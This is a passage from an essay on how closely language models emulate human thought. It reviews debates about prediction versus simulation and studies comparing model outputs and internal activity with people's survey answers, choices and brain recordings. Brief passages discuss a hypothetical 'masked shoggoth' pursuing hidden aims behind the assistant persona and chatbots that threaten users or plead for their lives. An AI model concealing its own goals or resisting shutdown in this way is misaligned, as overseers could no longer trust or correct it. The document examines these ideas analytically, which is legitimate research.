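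Kulveit thinks the differences come from the data, the architecture and the limits on each system's resources. A system with limited resources has to prioritize some predictions over others, which can make it more or less like a human. If a pupil always forgets to carry when adding, the easiest way to predict the pupil's answers is to add without carrying, as the pupil does. But predicting random mistakes would take an enormous amount of computation for very little gain. Similarly, if a text asked for nonsense words, an efficient predictor would spread its probability over many of them.

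Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do the task. He was arguing against the belief that a system trained to imitate human text can't acquire abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that this belief is wrong, but still thought that ranking the two tasks by difficulty made no sense. He gave the example that his phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and he can't, but this doesn't make the phone more capable than him overall.

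Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that models would think in very unhuman ways, but found it unhelpful to talk about how difficult the task was. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player can win a third of the time without doing anything difficult.

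These replies show that the difficulty of predicting people doesn't imply that a model thinks unlike them, at least for any model that someone could build. Real models get the predictions that require superhuman abilities wrong, such as those that involve factoring huge numbers, so these predictions are not evidence of how the models make the others. A later reviewer remarked under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a claim that models think differently depends on the task being different, and that its difficulty matters little.

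As Kulveit notes, a language model's task differs from a person's because it has to predict the writing of all humanity. He compares this with Amazon's software for recommending products to a hundred million customers. No single human mind could do that job, although a person who studied one customer closely might well make better recommendations to that customer. This difference seems a better reason to expect unfamiliar methods than anything about prime numbers.

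### The actress and the drunks

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases its argument on the range of people being predicted rather than the difficulty of predicting them. It describes an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually. She may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she won't get drunk. If she did, she would mix up drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and her predictions would suffer. Adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore move it away from drunkenness. Similarly, a model that became confused whenever it predicted the writing of someone on psychedelic drugs might expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

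One reply is that people often predict others by becoming a little like them. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, a person can let part of himself be angry and see what he feels like doing. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that this works only because his brain has the same basic structure as Alice's and can serve as a template for hers. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain and has to learn from scratch to predict many different people. The Yudkowsky and Soares page adds that good reasoning under uncertainty rarely looks like a detailed simulation of the event, because it has to keep track of many possibilities at once. It concludes that kind or noble behavior in a model is a mask over something not very human.

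The argument works well for drunkenness. Alcohol impairs the whole brain, including whatever part does the predicting, so being drunk would make the predictions worse. Much other human thinking, though, improves predictions when the predictor does it too. For example, working out what the knight threatens, as a chess commentator does, helps to predict the next line of the commentary. The actress shows that a predictor as a whole need not be in the state of the person it predicts. But the strong form of the emulation claim needs only some of the steps between question and answer to resemble a person's, and the actress may well have such steps in the "parts of her brain" that the argument allows for.

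The point about templates is also strongest at the start of training, when a network has random weights and no human habits of thought to draw on. Once it has learned to follow one writer's reasoning about trains and timetables, it can reuse the same machinery for the next writer with little extra learning. But it learned that machinery from text, and the machinery may have been an odd way to follow the reasoning to begin with.

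One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* took a position in between. They argued that a system can predict things without simulating them, but the more detailed its predictions have to be, the more it must contain something that corresponds to a simulation. On this view, a model could resemble a human mind more closely as its predictions become more accurate, but this leaves open how close the resemblance is in any real model.

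### What evidence bears on the solution?

Christiano proposed a test of how much a model relies on human reasoning steps. The model predicts how a news story will turn out, first directly and then by writing out the reasoning of a person thinking about the story step by step. If the step-by-step prediction is better, the model gets some of its ability by following human reasoning, and the steps lead to right answers for the same reasons they do when people take them. If the direct prediction is better, the model has learned something about news stories that it didn't get by retracing anyone's thoughts.

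Christiano expected models to predict people partly by copying the steps of human thinking and partly in other ways. A model has absorbed a lot about news stories that no person could put into words, but he thought copying human steps would be the most useful way to apply models to most jobs. He said a model that predicted perfectly would hardly need the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models got that good.

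According to 2023 work cited in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, a network trained on prediction can learn some tasks with many steps only if the training text spells out each intermediate step. This favors Christiano's second route, since the written reasoning supplies something the network couldn't work out by itself. But this applies only to the written steps, and the network may do something that no person does between one step and the next.

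Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic looked inside the company's model Claude to see how it predicts where lines will break in a page of text. The network must track how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions, and it compares the count with the length of the line by rotating such curves. By Alexander's admittedly rough account, a separate internal feature for every possible count would take about a hundred features, and a single quantity that rises with the count would be too imprecise.

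Alexander doesn't take this finding as support for Yudkowsky, even though nobody breaks lines this way on purpose. He found neuroscientists describing the brain's location-tracking cells in terms of similarly strange shapes, doughnuts in many dimensions, though people are unaware of them as they walk around. Strangeness at this level therefore doesn't distinguish models from brains. The strong form is about concepts and inferences, which are a level or two higher. Line breaks are also a poor test of it because they are usually set by software or by a typist glancing at the margin, so there is little human reasoning to copy.

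Alexander's larger argument is that humans are predictors too. Evolution gave the brain ways to learn from experience, and he thinks the most powerful is predicting the next sensation and correcting the errors. AI companies trained their networks to predict the next token. "Predictor" therefore describes the task that shaped the system, and it applies to a person about as well as to Claude.

If this is right, Yudkowsky can't conclude that language models think in alien ways just because they are predictors. Alexander doesn't claim that brains and language models think alike because both are predictors, and that wouldn't follow either. He expects their methods to differ somewhat, perhaps in important ways, depending on what each had to predict. His account of the brain is also open to dispute. *Foom & Doom 2*, for example, attributes human competence to reinforcement learning.

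### Does the network or the character choose?

Yudkowsky denies in his title that language models are imitators, and in his last line that they are simulators. In a September 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer janus had argued that they are simulators. Alexander explains the essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which determine how a world develops over time and govern both a rock and a general with a plan. In the same way, a language model determines how a text develops word by word, and characters with quite different aims can appear in the text. Janus calls these characters simulacra.

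On this view, the simulator has no goals involving the reader. One user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a very smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The first time, the model continued a text containing a question, and the likely continuation wasn't clever. Alexander adds that a person hired to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone a librarian at Oxford. GPT doesn't consider this, even if it could explain how to make the call.

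The disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about words. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* used a distinction from Cleo Nardo. The network on its own predicts, because it only returns probabilities. When a program uses it to generate text, characters appear who talk and act, so the network and the program together simulate. "Simulator" here means something that continues a text by rules it has learned, and janus does not claim that the network contains detailed working models of people.

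Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this idea by suggesting that people treat a chatbot as playing a role, so that they can speak of its beliefs and wishes without taking them literally. On this view, if a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup claims that France are the champions, it is playing a well-informed person of 2018, who would sincerely believe this. A chatbot that threatens its users or pleads for its life is playing a character from one of many human stories in which someone does that. They argue that there is no further agent behind the role with plans of its own.

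An actress, by contrast, has a life outside the theater. The comparison in *If Anyone Builds It* therefore implies that something remains when the performance ends, and the book says that what lies behind the mask is unknown. Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, where an outer agent plays the assistant for its own reasons. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no interest in what the assistant does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the assistant's character explains.

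The difficulty of predicting people has no bearing on whether a base model contains an outer agent with aims apart from its characters', since a superb predictor could still be indifferent to everything its characters do. The network's own words never become part of the text it trains on, so pretraining never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. This counts against an outer agent, though not decisively, because training can leave a network with tendencies that nobody rewarded. Better evidence would come from having one model play characters with opposed aims. If they all steered events toward the same end, and none of them had any reason to want it, something other than the characters would be choosing. Shanahan and colleagues mainly limit their account to base models, and say that reinforcement learning may blur the line between simulator and character.

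The answer may make little difference to the people affected by what a model does. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage even if it is only playing a part.

The distinction between the network and its characters matters to the emulation claim because it determines what is supposed to resemble a person. A computer that runs a brain emulation doesn't have to be humanlike itself. If janus is right, the network is like that computer, and the characters are what might think like humans. A character can then be quite human even if the actress argument is correct about the network.

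But a character may not have made a choice that a person in its place would have made. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot agrees to think of an object. A human player picks one and sticks to it. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't report how often it happens, but anyone can try it.

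In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a human player's state $x(t)$ includes the chosen object from the first question onward, and that object shapes every answer. The chatbot's answers can look the same without any such state, so the game is a simple example of matching outputs produced by different inner steps. Shanahan and colleagues also mention an easy remedy, letting the chatbot write the object down in notes the user can't see. The object would then shape the chatbot's answers much as it shapes a person's, although it would be stored in the text and not in the network.

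## How closely do language models reproduce what people say and do?

A model can give the same answers as a person through different steps, so researchers often measure the answers alone. They usually give a model a survey or psychology experiment that people have also completed, and compare the results. Models are best at matching average answers, worse at matching the spread of answers, and worst at matching a particular person's answers.

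### Average moral judgments

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts from earlier psychology studies. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. But its training text may well have included the descriptions, or sentences much like them.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how much of this match remains after a small change of wording. They reworded 30 of the descriptions so that each looked similar but meant something different. In one, a man who cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now does so "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, including Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1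 with extra training on psychology experiments.

| Rater | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People's average rating of the beard cutting rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns at about 3.8.

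Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize from similar wording instead of similar meaning, and that they do not simulate human psychology. This is a broad conclusion to draw from 30 items and four models that are now old, one of which, GPT-4o-mini, was small even when it was new. Some of the reworded items are also strange, such as one in which someone closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. People don't seem to have read all of the items carefully, since they gave an average rating of +1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection.

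The design is still good, because a high correlation on published items can't show whether a model is judging the case or recognizing the sentence. For these four models, much of the match did not carry over to new sentences. It would be easy to test whether the best models of 2026 do better, and I would not assume the answer from these results.

### Choices in psychology experiments

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to build one model that predicts human choices in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in the 2024 preprint *Centaur*, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. They first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of plain-English transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In one common type of experiment, a person repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how much it pays.

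The team left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, to predict the participants' choices. The transcripts also contained the instructions, but the team did not count errors in predicting those. They trained on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested on the other 10 percent.

On the test participants, Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44 (in natural logarithms), which is what a model gets if it gives the choice that the person made a probability of about 64 percent. Llama without the extra training had a loss of 0.58, or about 56 percent. Specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks had a loss of 0.56, or about 57 percent. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment, and even without training in predicting experiments, Llama came close to them on average.

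Centaur did well on some new experiments too. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur predicted choices in a version about magic carpets with a lower loss than the specialized model (0.51 against 0.61). It predicted choices among three slot machines, although no experiment in the dataset had exactly three. It also had a lower loss than Llama (1.65 against 1.92) on questions from a law school admission test, which required a kind of reasoning that the team had kept out of the training data.

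In most of these tests, Centaur is given everything the participant has done so far and predicts only the next choice. This is easier than simulating a participant from start to finish. If someone sticks with the same slot machine nine times out of ten, a program that always predicts "the same again" will be right 90 percent of the time, but it can't predict which machine the person would start with or what would make them switch.

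In a harder test, the model completes the whole experiment, with its own choices fed back to it. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way on three tasks. With two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In another task, it matched some of the variation among people as well as the average. Like different people, it learned only from past rewards in some runs, planned ahead in some and did a bit of both in others.

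*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also compared how well Centaur predicts and generates human behavior on three tasks, with less favorable results. It too found that Centaur predicts well, but that the behavior Centaur generates differs systematically from human behavior, which means it is not yet a reliable stand-in for participants. Whether Centaur can act like a participant is therefore disputed, although its ability to predict a person's next choice is well supported.

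Other critics have looked for tasks where Centaur outperforms people. Skeptics quoted in a news article in Science (2025) point out that it can recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman speed. Schröder and colleagues report that Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), also object that nothing limits Centaur to what human minds can do, and add that nobody had yet given it difficult tests.

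Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether Centaur understands its tasks. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they replaced the instruction in multiple-choice questions from Centaur's training data with "Please choose option A." A model that understood this would choose A. They took Centaur's responses as a sign that it had learned statistical patterns in the questions. Ding compares it to an overprepared student who has picked up tricks for guessing the answers. A test won't reveal this problem if its questions allow the same tricks as the training questions. Splitting the participants 90 to 10 between training and testing doesn't help, because both groups answered the same questions.

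(Some critics, such as *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), mainly object to treating Centaur as a model of cognition. That is a question about mechanism, and it would arise even if every prediction were perfect.)

### The spread of answers

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on predicting how a group's answers divide among the options. It combined 20 datasets covering opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries.

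Their score uses the total variation distance (TVD) between two sets of percentages, which is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one set into the other. If $P$ is how people answered, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ is an even split among the options, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. Suppose 80 percent of people say yes and 20 percent say no. An even split is off by 0.30. A model that predicts 62 percent yes is off by 0.18, so it scores 40. (The actual benchmark averages the bottom of the fraction over each dataset, since otherwise a question on which people split evenly would mean dividing by zero.)

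The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, making them less accurate than assuming an even split. Larger models did better. Letting a model reason before answering did not help, and Hu and colleagues guess that deliberation makes the answers too rational.

The models were best at predicting answers to surveys of opinions and attitudes. They were worse at predicting choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. On tests of Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and ratings of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that split answers evenly among the options. The models were also less accurate for specific groups than for whole populations, at least on questions where the groups disagree. Asking about people with a particular level of religious practice lowered the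 score by about 10 points, while asking about men or women lowered it by about 1.

Centaur scored 8.5 on this benchmark, better than its base model, but the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model scored 16.6. These results are hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behavior "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agrees. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and tuning made the predictions worse above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 is a split of about 76 percent to 24. Many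 political questions divide people more evenly than that. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to post-training narrowing the range of a model's answers.

SimBench scored base models on the probability they gave each option, but asked tuned models to state percentages, such as 30 percent for A and 70 percent for B, because this worked much better. A model that states percentages is forecasting what a group will say, as a pollster might, rather than answering as a member of the group. Tuned models can apparently predict human disagreement better than their own answers reproduce it, so their SimBench scores may overstate how well a crowd of simulated people would reproduce the real spread of answers.

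Newer models seem to predict survey answers quite closely. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples, predicted the answers of European groups with a total variation distance of about 0.06 on opinion surveys, and 0.037 and 0.033 on a set of new questions. About 3 to 6 people in 100 would have to change their answers to match the predictions. These figures aren't comparable with SimBench scores, because the questions differ and the predictions aren't compared with an even split across the possible answers.

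These scores also need a baseline. The paper's own, much smaller model had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.045 on a set of questions it had not trained on, while using the national figure for every group gave 0.056. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from groups within a country answering in similar ways. Getting the direction of the differences between groups right is a better sign of knowledge about them. The small model did so 84 percent of the time, the two Claude models 83 and 81 percent, and a statistical model based on demographics 77 percent.

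### What "85 percent accurate" means

The best-known attempt to copy individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their childhood, work, family and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test, games and experiments. The researchers put each person's interview transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

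The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85 percent on the General Social Survey. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, this does not mean that the agents gave the same answer as the person 85 percent of the time. It is a normalized accuracy. Suppose an agent matches a person on 69 percent of answers, and the person matches their own earlier answers on 81 percent. Dividing one by the other gives

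$$\frac{0.69}{0.81} \approx 0.85$$

People change their minds, misread questions and choose almost at random between "agree" and "somewhat agree", so it would be unfair to expect a copy of someone to match that person's answers more closely than the person would when asked again.

Normalized accuracy can make an agent look much better than it is. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a program that always says yes is right 80 percent of the time without using any information about the individual. If people repeat their own answers 90 percent of the time, the program's normalized accuracy is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.

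Something similar happens with real data. Park and colleagues have since revised their paper and rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. In the revised version, predicting that everyone will give the most common answer to each question is right 59.3 percent of the time, and people match their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives this uniform prediction a normalized accuracy of 0.75.

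A more informative scale would put zero at this baseline, 59.3 percent, and one at the person's own consistency, 79.5 percent. The interview agents in the revised paper match people on 69.4 percent of answers, which would score 0.5. Agents that know only a person's demographics, such as age, race and political orientation, match on 60.4 percent, which would score about 0.05. The difference looks much smaller in normalized accuracy, where the two score 0.87 and 0.76.

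### Digital twins with 500 answers

Park and colleagues did not make their 2024 data public, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing digital twins. They had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions over several weeks, which took each person almost two and a half hours on average. The questions covered personality, intelligence, money, well-known experiments on biases, and whether people would buy various products. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers and asked it to predict their responses to the experiments and the product questions.

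The twins were 71.7 percent accurate and people repeating their own answers were 81.7 percent accurate, so the twins were about 88 percent as accurate as people repeating themselves. Random guessing was 59.2 percent accurate, or 72 percent by the same comparison. Guessing scores this high because the measure gives partial credit. On a seven-point scale, an answer of 6 when the person said 5 counts as 0.83, since it is off by one-sixth of the range.

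The twins fully reproduced only eight of the 15 experimental effects that the participants showed. They did not fully reproduce anchoring, in which a high or low number mentioned beforehand shifts people's estimates toward it. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, regardless of the anchor. About 45 percent of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that was less dangerous than the disease, compared with 4 percent of twins.

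Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the twins a much harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with its person's answers to the 500 questions in the prompt, some 128,000 characters of text. The researchers compared these twins with versions that knew less:

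| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding more than 480 answers to the demographic information improved accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The correlation rose to 0.20, which is still weak and accounts for about 4 percent of the variation among people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

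The twins' averages were only moderately accurate, differing from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues note that this is about the error one would expect from estimating the human average by asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Familiar experiments made the twins seem more accurate than they were. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment from 2003 but not in a new one. The classic result is presumably in the training text. Schröder and colleagues looked for the same problem in moral scenarios, and it suggests giving less weight to any success on a published experiment.

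### How accuracy can be high and correlation low

Twins can have an accuracy of 75 percent and a correlation of only 0.20 when most people give the same answer. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 say yes to a question. The twins predict no for 10 of the 100, and 4 of those 10 did say no. The twins are then right about 78 people, slightly worse than always predicting yes. But they are better than chance at identifying who says no, since 10 people picked at random would include only 2 who said no, on average. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's is 0.17. Nearly all of the accuracy comes from the fact that most people say yes, while the correlation measures how well the twins distinguish the people who say no from those who say yes.

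The correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics answer 3 for both. Twins given more information answer 3 and 5. Every answer is still off by one point, but the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

Correlations can also be confusing because studies compute them in two ways. Park and colleagues' first version reported much higher correlations than the mega-study, but it computed them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure for almost everyone just by predicting general preferences, such as liking holidays better than dental appointments. The mega-study computed correlations across people for each question, where predicting general preferences doesn't help.

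The twins' accuracy may be limited because people are hard to predict from this kind of information. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method, on the same 500 answers together with other participants' responses to the question being predicted. Even with training data from 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no one's responses to the new questions, did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people. That makes them useful when the alternative is to run a study on 180 people, but they are still far from being copies of individuals.

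### Better results in 2026

The revised version of Park and colleagues' study offers considerably stronger support for the idea that models can copy individuals. With both the interview and survey answers in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's answers on 72.8 percent of General Social Survey questions. That is two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The researchers removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview or with other survey items. On the personality test, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.86, compared with 0.73 for agents given only demographics and 0.95 when people retook the test.

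The agents' answers were also more individual. Peng and colleagues had found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. In the revised study, agents given only demographics had the same problem, agreeing with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the person 61 percent. Agents given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent.

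The studies' results may differ partly because they used different models, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. The questions probably matter more. A two-hour interview about family, work and politics reveals a lot about how someone would answer a survey on the same topics. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The mega-study asked about topics such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, which are further from anything the participants had said about themselves.

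The revised study's own results on behavior support the same conclusion. In the games with real money, agents with the interview and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for agents with only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Two hours of conversation did not help the model predict whether someone would share money. People may not describe themselves accurately on this subject, or the model may be unable to infer what they do from what they say. The agents also remained more rational than people.

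More information also reduced the errors in averages and spread but did not remove them. The spread of the agents' survey answers was 87 percent of the human spread, up from 70 percent with demographics alone. In the five experiments, the agents exaggerated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2. A researcher who used these estimates to decide how many people to recruit would recruit far too few.

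### Sideloading

Some people have tried to copy themselves with a language model. Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and risks from AI, has built a model of himself using a method he calls "sideloading". He writes a very long prompt of facts about one person, including memories, opinions and habits of speech, and has a language model answer as that person. The person then reads the replies and corrects the prompt when one seems wrong.

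In most of the testing, which seems to have been informal, the person and people who know them judged whether the replies sounded right. This bears on one of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, whether acquaintances can tell the copy from the original. But whoever wrote the prompt can easily steer toward questions it covers, and a fluent reply in a familiar style is convincing even when it's wrong. A better test would leave some facts out of the prompt, ask about them, and compare the replies with those of a model given only the person's age, job and nationality. I know of no published test of this kind.

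The larger studies give some reason to doubt that length alone will help. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Peng and colleagues got about the same results from a 13,000-character summary as from the full 128,000 characters. A sideload could still do better by including things that surveys don't cover, such as private jokes or how someone behaved during a divorce.

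### Which kinds of fidelity hold up

There is good evidence that language models match people's average answers in opinion surveys and their average judgments in tasks like those in the published literature. The match is weaker in new experiments, where even prompts full of real people's answers produced averages about as reliable as those from a sample of ten people. Centaur, a language model, also learned to predict the next choices of people who were not in its training data, in tasks similar to those it was trained on.

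Language models can match the spread of people's answers to survey questions, especially if they estimate what percentage of people would give each answer instead of playing one person at a time. Simulated individuals are usually too similar to one another, too sensible and too well informed.

Language models can reproduce individual people to some degree, but how well they do so depends heavily on the task. Given hours of a person's self-description, a 2026 model can predict their attitudes and personality much better than a generic guess, and comes most of the way to matching how consistently the person answers the same questions twice. Detailed knowledge of a person has so far added little to predictions of what they do with money or how they respond to something they have never discussed. The weak form of the emulation claim is therefore best supported for what people say about themselves,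 which is also the kind of behavior that text records best.

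## Do the models work inside as human minds do?

The strong form of the emulation claim is about the steps between question and answer, which surveys don't reveal. Some researchers compare a model's internal activity with recordings of human brains. Others trace the model's steps and ask whether a person would take similar ones.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

To compare a model with a brain, researchers have people read or listen to stories while a scanner records activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. They give a language model the same text and record its activations, the numbers its units compute as it reads. Then they look for a formula that turns the activations into the brain activity. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the activations for one sentence, and let $y$ list one voxel's responses to the same sentences. A method called ridge regression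 finds the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the weights small, and the researchers choose its strength $\lambda$. Without the second term, some combination of activations would fit the noise, because there are many activations and few sentences.

The researchers then use $w$ to predict responses to text they had left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Because brain recordings are noisy, even an excellent model's correlation would be well below 1. So they estimate a noise ceiling, which is how well other people's brain activity predicts this person's, and divide the correlation by it. A model with a correlation of 0.2 where the ceiling is 0.4 gets a score of 0.5.

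In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used this method to follow eight models of different sizes through training. They used five sets of recordings from the brain's language network, a group of mostly left-sided regions that respond strongly to language and hardly at all to music or arithmetic.

The brain scores stayed at their pre-training level for roughly the first 128 million tokens of training. They then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the way through training, and stayed about level after that. The scores rose as the models got better at grammar, but the models' world knowledge and commonsense reasoning kept improving long after the scores leveled off.

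Untrained models, with random weights, scored about half as high as trained ones. An architecture that combines information from several words contributed most to the untrained models' scores. About half of the match may therefore have little to do with learning from human text.

The team also compared the models with 180 people who read stories word by word at their own pace. People tend to slow down at words that are hard to predict. Early in training, the models' loss on each word tracked these slowdowns, but the match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting words. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as a sign that such models use different mechanisms from those people use to understand language.

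Other studies disagree with some of these findings. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models with brain scans and found that larger models matched better, but AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict the match once they compared the same number of units from each model. The 2024 study used a different measure, based on whether the sentences that produce similar activity in a model also do so in a brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider that measure unsuitable for the available recordings, partly because it doesn't distinguish well enough between a model given the real text and one given random tokens. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) found that the match rises and falls in distinct phases during training, so the plateau after the early peak may not be general.

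Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about reasoning. People with damage confined to the language network lose much of their language but can still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others believe. Those abilities depend mostly on other parts of the brain, which these recordings don't cover.

### Why a match doesn't mean a shared mechanism

A rich enough description of a sentence will predict almost anything that depends on the sentence. A model's activations carry information about a word's length, grammar, topic and emotional tone, among much else, and the regression can pick out whatever helps predict the activity of a given voxel. The prediction can succeed even if the brain computes that information differently or uses it for another purpose.

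Models trained only on text show how misleading this can be. They have never received any sound, yet they predict activity in early auditory cortex, which handles low-level features of speech, when people listen to stories. Oota, Çelik and colleagues, in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2024), removed simple features such as the number of letters from the models' activations, and much of this ability disappeared. Long written words tend to take longer to say, so a text model can predict something about the response to a sound without processing sound at all. (The models still predicted activity in later language regions, so word length doesn't explain everything.)

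According to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argued in 2023 that models match brains because both represent similar features of language, not because both have the same computational objective, such as predicting the next word. This is a problem for using brain scores to prove Cannell's suggestion that brains and language models learn similar internal functions.

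Better evidence that the features themselves are shared comes from work by Tuckute and colleagues, which the 2026 paper also describes. They used a language model to produce sentences meant to strongly activate or quiet a person's language network, and the sentences had the intended effect. This is harder than fitting existing recordings. But the model could still be using a different mechanism from the brain's, just as someone can learn which jokes make a friend laugh without sharing the friend's sense of humor.

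### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability researchers study the model's computations directly, without reference to the brain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, diagrammed how its features influenced one another, and checked the diagram by changing features in the original model.

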